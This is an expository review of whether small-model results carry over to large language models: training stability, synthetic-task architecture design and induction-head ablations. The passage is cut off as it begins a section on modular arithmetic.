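Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, and $\ell^*$ is the best loss in the range. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 10.4 and reaches 3.0 at its best learning rate. If three of the seven runs end at or above the starting loss and the other four end within 0.2 of the best, the sensitivity is a little over 3. If a remedy brings those three runs within 0.2 of the best as well, the sensitivity falls below 0.2.

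Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without query-key normalization, but adding it let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still increased with model size, and adding layers increased it faster than widening them. The maximal update parametrization, a way of keeping the best learning rate the same across widths, did not remove the need for query-key normalization.

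Normalization did not change the loss at learning rates below the one at which the ordinary models diverged, so its benefit is specific to preventing divergence. Gated attention, by contrast, lowered perplexity even in versions that left the attention sink in place.

The output logits drifted too, becoming very negative towards the end of training in a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1. This instability occurred at every size in models without weight decay, and z-loss prevented it. Weight decay also helped in the larger models. *Purrception* (2025) describes a similar late failure in the larger versions of an image-generating transformer. A related method that uses a squared-error loss did not fail this way, so the developers suspected that the final softmax was the cause. Adding z-loss stopped the divergence.

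Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether large attention logits do harm by themselves, by forcing them on a 10-million-parameter model. The loss worsened when the largest logits reached about 1,000. At 10,000, the model made worse predictions than a model that uses only the current token.

### Testing in the reverse direction

Wortsman and colleagues tried these large-model remedies in small models, the reverse of the usual test. The remedies worked, which makes it more likely that small and large models have the same failure, because normalizing queries and keys would probably do little for a model that diverged for an unrelated reason.

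But the same remedy can work on failures with different causes. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) made models diverge by inserting random tokens into the training text. When 70% of the tokens were noise, all 20 runs of a 540-million-parameter model diverged, but none did with query-key normalization. The learning rate alone did not cause the divergence, since 20 runs on clean text with the same settings were all stable.

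The noisy runs also differed from those that failed because of a high learning rate. At step 1,000, high-rate runs that later diverged had attention logits above about 4,000. With noisy data, divergence began once the logits exceeded about 1,800, and the parameters were smaller. Normalization limits the logits in both cases, so its success is little evidence about why they grew.

How the stability limit changes with model size is better evidence that small and large models fail for the same reason. Without normalization, the highest safe learning rate fell as models grew, which connects failures in small models at high learning rates with failures in large models at ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues also found the same threshold of about 4,000 in models with 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

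Another weakness of a reverse test is that researchers who already know the remedy can keep changing the small model until it fails in a way the remedy fixes. They can't do this when they predict the behaviour of a model they haven't trained yet.

### Two forecasts at 4.8 billion parameters

Wortsman and colleagues made such a prediction about attention logits. For each learning rate, they plotted the largest logit at step 2,000 against model size and fitted a quadratic curve. Every run with a logit above 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at 4.8 billion parameters, the next size they planned to train, so they predicted that a model of that size would diverge without query-key normalization. It did, and its largest logit was close to the value on the curve.

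This was a single run, and chance can decide whether a model near the limit diverges. Zhang and colleagues show four runs, differing only in random seed, of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise. Two of the four diverged. The accurate forecast of the logit is therefore stronger evidence than the divergence.

Wortsman and colleagues also looked for problems that nobody had documented well. They noticed that gradients shrank as model size and learning rate increased. This matters because AdamW, the version of Adam they used, computes each update before scaling by the learning rate as

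$$\Delta = \frac{v}{\sqrt{u}+\epsilon}$$

where $v$ and $u$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. The small constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. When the gradient itself is only about $10^{-8}$, the update is half its intended size, and it shrinks further as the gradient does. Wortsman and colleagues attribute the small gradients to growth in the residual stream, because the final normalization step divides the gradient by the size of its input.

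In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, the updates shrank as expected. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ prevented the gradients from collapsing and improved the loss, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge. The gradients had already fallen to $\epsilon$ at the largest size and learning rate in the experiments, so this was closer to catching a problem early than to predicting it.

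The models in the same experiment normalized queries and keys by default, and they could train at 30 times the learning rate at which the unnormalized model of the same size diverged.

### QK-Clip and Kimi K2

Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained *Kimi K2* with Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each update. In their experiments, attention logits exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW. They ruled out query-key normalization because Kimi K2 stores its keys in compressed form to save memory and does not compute the full keys when it generates text. Their remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the parameters instead.

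After each training step, QK-Clip compares the largest logit in each head, $S_h$, with a threshold $\tau$. For ordinary attention it then rescales that head's query and key matrices:

$$W_q^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_q^h, \qquad W_k^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_k^h, \qquad \gamma_h = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_h}\right)$$

With a threshold of 100, a head whose largest logit is 400 has a $\gamma_h$ of 0.25. QK-Clip halves both matrices, so the same inputs now give a largest logit of 100. It leaves heads below the threshold unchanged. In Kimi K2, all heads share one part of the key, so QK-Clip scales only the query for that part.

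The *Kimi K2* report describes these runs, all with mixture-of-experts models:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.5B | Muon, with and without clipping at 30 | Almost no difference in loss |
| 53B | 9B | Muon without clipping | Largest logit soon exceeded 1,000 |
| 1.04T | 32B | Muon with clipping at 100 | No loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens |

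The 53-billion-parameter run showed that logits explode with Muon, and the 3-billion-parameter runs showed that clipping does little harm. None of these runs showed that clipping prevents divergence, so the final run was the first test of that claim.

In that run, the largest logit rose quickly to the cap of 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, when it began to fall. The plateau shows only that QK-Clip was working. The later decline is more informative because clipping did not force it. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once, and none did after that. The smooth loss is encouraging, but without an unclipped run of the same size we can't tell how many spikes clipping prevented.

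Bai and colleagues also hypothesize about why Muon makes logits explode. Muon's updates are equally strong in every direction of a parameter matrix, which may make them more likely to reinforce a direction that is already strong. Attention multiplies two such matrices, so the effect would compound. In a 16-billion-parameter model, they found that Muon did spread the parameters' strength over more directions than Adam. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the logits later fell. The success of QK-Clip doesn't test the hypothesis, because clipping lowers the logits whatever made them grow.

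### Other models and optimizers

Some later developers have used clipping with Muon, and others have used normalization. *Motif 3* (2026) used a clipping threshold of 100 for most of training and 200 for long texts. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) normalize their queries and compressed keys, which let the developers use Muon without QK-Clip. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) adapts normalization to the kind of attention used in Kimi K2 and compares it with clipping in a 400-million-parameter model. Normalization kept the logits lower than clipping did and produced fewer large gradient spikes.

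Whether developers normalize attention heads separately or together can matter more with Muon than with AdamW. Wortsman and colleagues, who used AdamW, found that normalizing each head separately was only slightly better than normalizing all heads together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon in the configuration of OLMo-3 7B, which normalizes all heads together. A few heads came to dominate, the logits kept growing and the gradients eventually spiked. Normalizing each head separately stopped the logits from growing.

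In a layer with 32 heads of 128 entries each, normalizing all 4,096 entries together allows one head to take up almost the whole length of both the query and the key. That head's logits can then reach 362, compared with 11.3 if the layer normalizes each head separately.

Learned gains can also undo the remedy over time. The largest logit levelled off in the 400-million-parameter model, but *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), about a model that makes predictions from tables, reports that the learned attention scales kept growing despite normalization. The developers first saw excessive growth in longer runs and larger models, so a short test in a small model could easily have missed it. They removed the gains from the released version.

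QK-Clip does not always prevent training failures at high learning rates. *Musec* (2026) compares optimizers on three small language models at learning rates up to 0.8. At the highest rates, Muon failed on all three models, while Muon with QK-Clip failed on two and reached a much worse loss on the third. Something besides large attention logits probably goes wrong at these rates.

Normalization may also reduce accuracy. A longer query makes a head's attention more selective, and a longer key can attract more attention, so rescaling both removes information. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proposes encoding these lengths in a bounded form instead. This gave a lower loss than normalization in models from 190 million to 7 billion parameters.

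Large logits do not always indicate instability. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model with 7 billion parameters. The largest logits came from attention-sink heads. Further training with either AdamW or Muon changed the maximum by no more than 1%.

How fast logits change may therefore matter as well as how large they are. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) tests adjusting the learning rates of the query and key parameters to limit how much the logits change at each step. Training was about as stable as with normalization, although nothing capped the logits. The experiments covered one model design and only 5,000 steps, too few to rule out the slow growth that appeared in longer runs elsewhere.

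## Do architectures designed on synthetic tasks help language models in the predicted way?

Researchers also use small models to design new architectures. They invent a synthetic task, which is artificial data that exercises one skill, and find out which networks learn it well. They expect the better design to make a better language model. Three projects have tested such designs in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and most of the designs helped. One group also correctly predicted which tokens would benefit most. But another project's small models improved most in multi-step reasoning, and that gain has not appeared in its large models.

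### Associative recall

Associative recall means finding an earlier occurrence of something and reproducing what followed it. Take the sequence

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? B ?

where the correct answers are 4, 6 and 3. A language model needs this skill when a text mentions "Tim Rice" once and later gets to "Tim" again. Attention makes recall easy because a head can compare the current token with every earlier one, as induction heads do. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have looked for cheaper replacements.

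One replacement is the convolution:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} k_j \odot u_{i-j}$$

$u_{i-j}$ is the vector $j$ positions back, and $k_j$ holds the learned weights for that distance. The weights depend only on distance, not on the text. In the sequence above, the answer is 9 positions behind the second A, 7 behind the second C and 11 behind the second B, and other sequences need other distances. A gated convolution also multiplies $y_i$ by a second quantity computed from the input, so it can suppress what it doesn't need. It still has to carry information from every distance that might matter, which takes many channels when the sequence is long.

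Other replacements keep a memory of fixed size. In the simplest version, the memory is a matrix. Each token adds $v k^{\top}$, the outer product of its value and key, and the model reads the memory by multiplying it by a query. Suppose the memory holds two pairs whose keys have length one and a dot product of 0.3. A query equal to the first key returns $v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$, so the second value contaminates the answer. At most 128 keys with 128 entries each can be mutually perpendicular, so a long text must cause some contamination unless the model leaves tokens out or lets old ones fade.

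### Which tokens account for the gap

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using either attention or convolutions, most of them gated. The best gated convolutions had a perplexity up to 2.1 points higher than attention. To locate this gap, they separated the tokens that probably need recall from the rest. They counted a token as needing recall if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same text but occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The frequency limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorise.

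Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, while Hyena, a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 3.43.

Gated convolutions had perfectly solved earlier synthetic recall tasks, which had one question per sequence, always in the same position, and fewer than 50 different tokens. The deficit appeared when Arora and colleagues designed a harder task with several questions at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192. Two-layer attention models solved it with vectors of 64 entries at every length up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens. The earlier tasks were too easy to reproduce the deficit, so researchers who relied on them had no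 reason to expect a gap in language models.

### Did the gain fall on the recall tokens?

If fixed weights are the problem, adding a little attention in the right places should fix it. Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of a plain gated convolution, 6% to 10% of the total layers. In the main version, attention acted only at tokens that had already occurred in the text, while in a control version it acted at random tokens. Under this explanation, the main version's gain should be concentrated on recall tokens, and the control should do much worse. The table gives perplexities.

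| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 125M | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Convolution only | 168M | 12.90 | 8.68 | 13.29 |
| With attention at random tokens | 162M | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.83 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 162M | 11.06 | 2.70 | 12.19 |
| Ordinary transformer | 360M | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Convolution only | 354M | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
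| With attention at random tokens | 365M | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 365M | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| With attention at all tokens | 351M | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed 97% of the overall perplexity gap at the smaller size and 94% at the larger. It closed 85% of the gap in loss on the larger model's recall tokens. A version that learned where to apply attention, with 256 positions per text, closed 72%.

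In the larger model, the loss fell by 0.93 on recall tokens and by 0.09 on the others. A change that helped all tokens equally would have lowered both by about 0.14, so the gain was strongly concentrated on recall tokens, as the explanation predicted.

Recall tokens are so rare that they contributed only about 40% of the total improvement in the larger model. The rest came from other tokens. One likely reason is that the main version used attention at every repeated token, including every repeated "the", and most of these don't count as recall tokens. The plain convolution also had problems beyond recall, since recall tokens account for only about half of its deficit at this size, compared with an average of 82% for the whole set of models.

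The control results are less clear-cut. Random attention made the larger model worse but closed about 40% of the smaller model's overall gap, so some of the benefit at that size may come from having any attention at all. Attention at all tokens in the three layers beat the ordinary transformer by 0.85 points, but the two were almost equal on recall tokens, so recall can't explain that advantage.

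### Predicting a ranking

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, predicted more broadly that an architecture which handles a set of simple token tasks well will also have low perplexity as a large language model. Three of their six tasks test recall: one in its basic form, one with keys and values that span several tokens, and one with irrelevant tokens mixed in. The others test copying selected tokens in order, compressing a sequence into one vector, and memorising fixed pairs from the training data.

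They tested 21 architectures on these tasks, each with only four layers and vectors of 128 entries. Then they trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each architecture and amount of compute, they estimated the lowest perplexity achievable with any combination of model size and training length.

The synthetic tasks suggested four changes to Hyena, including attention in some of its layers and a mixture of experts. As the average synthetic score rose across the improved versions, perplexity fell roughly in a straight line at every amount of computing tested. Perplexity also fell as the synthetic score rose in Mamba, which has a fixed-size memory, but that comparison included only the original and one hybrid. The relation was noisier between different families of architecture. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity, possibly because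 all the architectures did about equally well on it.

This correlation is useful for choosing designs but is weak evidence about why they work. Attention and extra experts could lower perplexity for many reasons, and a correlation between two averages can't distinguish between them. The ranking prediction also lacks a check that Arora and colleagues had. They could have found an equal gain on all tokens, which would have counted against their explanation even if overall perplexity had fallen just as much.

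The ranking of architectures can also depend on details that the synthetic tasks leave out. When Poli and colleagues trained models on single bytes instead of tokens, transformers did worse than every alternative they tried, including those without attention. An average score gives each architecture only one rank, so it can't match both the ranking for tokens and the different ranking for bytes.

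### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025) argues in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* that recall is too shallow a test, because even very small networks can solve it. He designed five tasks meant to require many layers working together. They cover multi-step reasoning, reasoning over branching dependencies, storing facts, computing with stored facts, and the nested structure of language. His models had 8 or 12 layers and fewer than 100 million parameters on most tasks.

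His remedy starts from the way a transformer performs recall. One attention layer copies the first A into the vector of the 4 beside it, and a later layer lets the second A find that 4. Attention is an expensive way to pass something to the next token, so a Canon layer does it directly:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, and $w_0$ to $w_3$ are learned weights. Allen-Zhu placed these layers at up to four points in each transformer layer, which increased the parameter count by at most about 0.5%.

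The largest gains came on the multi-step task, in which the model reads a shuffled list of links, such as "a leads to b", and has to name the item $k$ links away without writing down the intermediate steps. When trained on up to eight steps, ordinary transformers almost always failed at four, while those with Canon layers exceeded 50% accuracy at eight.

The gain is too large to be explained by saving one attention layer. Allen-Zhu instead offers an explanation based on training, in which models learn to answer one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. To learn each new step, the lower layers must keep details that the previous step didn't need, often at earlier tokens. The training signal therefore has to travel back through both layers and tokens, and Canon layers give it a short path between neighbouring tokens.

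Two observations support his explanation over the simpler idea that Canon layers merely join up words split into several tokens. Putting Canon layers in the first layer alone produced only a small part of the gain. In some cases, Canon layers also made a large difference to how fast models learned multi-step questions but no difference for one-step questions. But neither observation isolates the path of the training signal. A direct test would keep the Canon layers' computation but stop gradients from flowing back through them to earlier tokens.

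### Canon layers in real pretraining

The predictions from the small models were more specific than a general ranking but less specific than a list of tokens that should improve. Canon layers should help transformers. They should help gated linear attention more than Gated DeltaNet, which corrects what its memory already holds before adding to it, and they should help Mamba2 least. With Canon layers, gated linear attention should match Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2.

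In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Canon's gains were generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) did 64 larger or longer training runs on better text. In the table below, the first number is for the ordinary transformer and the second for the one with Canon layers. MMLU tests knowledge and problem solving, and BabiLong hides short reasoning questions in irrelevant text. The last column shows how much less training text the Canon model needed to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score.

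| Parameters | Training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | BabiLong | Text saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 36.0 → 45.3 | 25% |
| 1.3B | 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 34.1 → 43.7 | 37% |
| 3B | 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 42.4 → 49.4 | 32% |
| 8B | 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 51.3 → 55.3 | 28% |

In all eight pairs of runs with matching learning rates, the run with Canon had the higher benchmark average. The earlier experiment was evidently not sensitive enough to show the effect, although Allen-Zhu can't tell whether the new runs showed it because they used more text or better text.

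The table shows the combined effect of two changes. Besides adding Canon layers, the Canon models applied rotary position encoding, the usual way of representing token positions in attention, to only a quarter of each head's entries. Allen-Zhu had found in the small models that this worked better with Canon layers.

The architectures with fixed-size memories already had a short convolution, so Canon layers had less to add. These are their averages on the same 13 benchmarks, without and with Canon layers.

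| Architecture | 1.3B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

As predicted, the first two nearly tied at every size, and their training losses were almost the same. Allen-Zhu concludes that DeltaNet's more elaborate memory may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens. The two are not quite equivalent, though, since Gated DeltaNet led by about one point on MMLU at 3 and 8 billion parameters.

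Allen-Zhu also reports that the gains followed the predicted order at every size. The benchmark averages don't fully support this, because at 3 billion parameters Mamba2 gained 1.2 points and Gated DeltaNet only 0.5. At 1.3 billion, Canon layers lowered Mamba2's MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, and he varied the learning rate but not the random seed.

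Two much larger models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), now include similar short convolutions, but adoption alone doesn't show what effect the convolutions have.

### Recall and two-step reasoning at 8 billion parameters

The same 64 runs provide a new test of the recall deficit. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and asked for one of the years. Without the Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, transformers stayed above 99%, while models with fixed-size memories scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter model with a fixed-size memory scored 68%, while both transformers of that size scored above 97%.

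The deficit that Arora and colleagues found in gated convolutions thus also exists in newer and larger architectures. In these newer designs, the input determines what the model stores and what it lets fade, so making a model adapt to its input doesn't alone solve the problem.

Allen-Zhu argues that the memory is large enough, with far more room than five names and years require. But in two of his three architectures, each head's keys have only 128 entries, so a head can't store 500 tokens without mixing them up. The model has to learn to select the few tokens to store before the question appears. In another of his results, the same models almost always recalled a "special magic number" hidden in 500 tokens, which fits this explanation because the number stands out from ordinary text.

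If these models recall poorly because they lack attention, adding some should restore recall at this size too. Allen-Zhu cites an earlier comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, in which adding attention layers to Mamba2 improved its ability to look up entries in a phone book.

In the small models, Canon layers had their largest effect on questions with several steps, but the large models show no clear benefit on such questions. Allen-Zhu gave the large models three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Without background text, every model scored within five points of chance except the two transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50%. With 500 tokens of background text, most of that advantage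 disappeared.

Allen-Zhu attributes the failure to the training text, which has too few examples of such reasoning. This is consistent with his earlier explanation, which already required training data with both easy and hard steps. But it also means these runs can't test the explanation, because Canon layers can't speed up the learning of a skill that the models barely learn. He recommends, for practical reasons, adding multi-step questions to ordinary pretraining text. Training two 1.3-billion-parameter models on that mix, one with Canon layers and one without, would also test his explanation. If it is right, Canon layers should make little difference on one-step questions and help more as the number of steps increases.

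## Do ablation and steering results from small models hold in large ones?

Ablation and steering act on models that are already trained, so researchers can try them on large models they couldn't afford to retrain. The results are mixed. Induction heads account for almost all in-context learning in very small transformers, but in models with more than 1 billion parameters, a different kind of attention head is mostly responsible for learning a task from examples in the prompt. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic represent numbers as points on circles. An 8-billion-parameter model represents numbers in a similar way, but editing this representation changes the answer only part of the time.

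### How an induction head copies

An induction head predicts that a token will be followed by whatever followed it last time, and it relies on a head in an earlier layer to do this. Suppose a text reads "Maria Lopez rang. Later Maria", with each word a single token. The earlier head copies information about "Maria" into the residual stream at the next token, "Lopez". At the second "Maria", the induction head then forms a query that matches any token preceded by "Maria", so it attends to "Lopez" and makes it more likely to come next. A one-layer model can't do this because its key for "Lopez" contains no information about the previous word.

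Elhage and colleagues had found this circuit in attention-only models with two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that it might also produce most of the in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts better the more of a text it has read, which they measured as

$$\text{score} = \mathcal{L}_{500} - \mathcal{L}_{50}$$

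where $\mathcal{L}_{500}$ is the average loss on the 500th token of a text and $\mathcal{L}_{50}$ the average loss on the 50th. After an early stage of training, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the later position, which means the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.

The evidence from small models is causal. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning turned out to come from induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer would be enough:

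$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head, and the new key mixes a token's own key with that of the token before it. The key for "Lopez" then includes information about "Maria" without needing an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

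Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence for large models. Induction heads formed in the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved, but the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints of each large model to establish the timing. They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and performed more abstract tasks. They tested one of these heads on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words. At each colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct category. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but the researchers did not ablate their largest models.

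If their explanation is correct, the missing experiment should show that removing the induction heads from a large model sharply reduces its in-context learning, while removing the same number of random heads does not.

### Ablations with large effects

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tried this on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few worked examples. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. Another was to sort pairs of words into four groups with meaningless labels.

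They ranked all heads by induction strength, measured as how strongly each head attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence in a repeated random sequence. Then they replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with that head's average output over other text. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 10 examples for the letter task and 20 for the word task.

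| Model and task | Intact | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

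Guessing would score 50% on the letter task and 25% on the word task. Ablating about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads removed three quarters of its advantage over guessing on the letter task. This appears to clearly support the prediction.

Smaller models give similar results. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters and removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Scores on simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% of their original level, respectively. Removing random heads raised the smallest model's score by 17.0% and lowered the others by 4.2% and 4.0%. The 17.0% rise shows that these scores can change a lot for no obvious reason, at least in the smallest model.

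The effect is stronger still when the task is to continue a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

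### Function-vector heads

None of these experiments tested whether the removed heads did anything besides induction. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", an induction head has no earlier "fast" to match, but a function-vector head could contribute something like "give the opposite".

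The two kinds of head have different tests. For induction, Yin and Steinhardt showed each model 50 random tokens twice and measured how much attention a head gave to the token after the earlier match. For the function-vector score, they first averaged a head's output over many correct prompts for a task $t$, which gives a vector $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average:

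$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output and $y$ is the right answer. If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt.

The study covered 12 models: seven from the Pythia family (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four versions of GPT-2 (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2-7B. In seven of the 12, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the top induction heads is therefore likely to remove some capacity for function vectors too, and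 removing more heads is likely to remove more of it.

They removed between 1% and 20% of heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples per prompt. When they ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, as in the earlier experiments, but removing function-vector heads lowered it even more.

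They then repeated the ablation while controlling for the overlap. When removing induction heads, they kept any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. The predicted effect of removing induction heads on few-shot accuracy largely disappeared. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing them did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

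The difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so an experiment at that size would not have shown that function-vector heads matter more. The difference also grew with size when Yin and Steinhardt did not apply their exclusion rule, so the rule did not create the trend.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures how much a head improves answers to few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures only whether it attends in a certain way to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, but heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks are likely to matter on another. Removing induction heads could also have a small effect because other components compensate for them. Even allowing for both points, the results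 contradict the prediction that removing induction heads from a large model would sharply reduce few-shot accuracy whatever else stayed in place.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. Olsson and colleagues made their claim about the loss at different positions in a text, which Yin and Steinhardt also tested. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with model size. The prediction was therefore more accurate for this measure than for few-shot accuracy, which is what people usually mean by in-context learning and what many other researchers had taken the prediction to cover.

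Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads might explain the large effects that Crosbie and Shutova found. They chose heads only by their attention to repeated tokens, so their top 3% could easily have included heads that also carry function vectors. The choice of measure can't explain the effects, since they also used few-shot accuracy.

A more specific experiment left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to the tokens that induction would select. On the letter task with ten examples, blocking this pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 65.3%, almost as much as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually did more harm than removal. The heads evidently depend on those tokens. On the letter task, however, the blocked tokens were the labels, colons and line breaks in the examples, and a function-vector head presumably has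 to read the labels too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the heads were performing induction or acting as function-vector heads.

The tasks also differ. Letter patterns with meaningless labels may depend more on matching and copying than antonyms or translation do, in which case both results could be right. Repeating the letter task while leaving the function-vector heads intact would show how much of the loss remains.

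### Induction heads during training

Models might need induction heads to learn a skill that they can later perform without them. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising when the function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads and found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but never the reverse. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism.

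Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't test this suggestion. Olsson and colleagues said their case was stronger for when in-context learning first appears than for the end of training. A direct test would suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

Sabry and Belz tried the opposite, encouraging induction heads. They added snippets to the training text, each a sequence of 20 random tokens repeated once, and gradually phased them out. At 130 and 500 million parameters, induction heads formed in earlier layers, but the models did no better on few-shot tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model did best on the simple tasks. This last result is weak evidence about whether more induction would help, because the snippets had not produced more of it. Among the heads that Sabry and Belz selected in each layer, 12 showed some induction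 in the ordinary model and only six in the model trained on snippets.

The snippets also replaced natural text. Perplexity on ordinary text was worse at every model size (14.9 instead of 14.1 in the largest), which could have hidden a small benefit.

### Adding with circles

Arithmetic allows a more exact prediction, because researchers have worked out an algorithm for it in small networks. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit $p$, like hours on a clock. Small transformers trained on this task can learn to represent each number as a position on several circles. On one circle, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. The network can then add two numbers with a standard identity:

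$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

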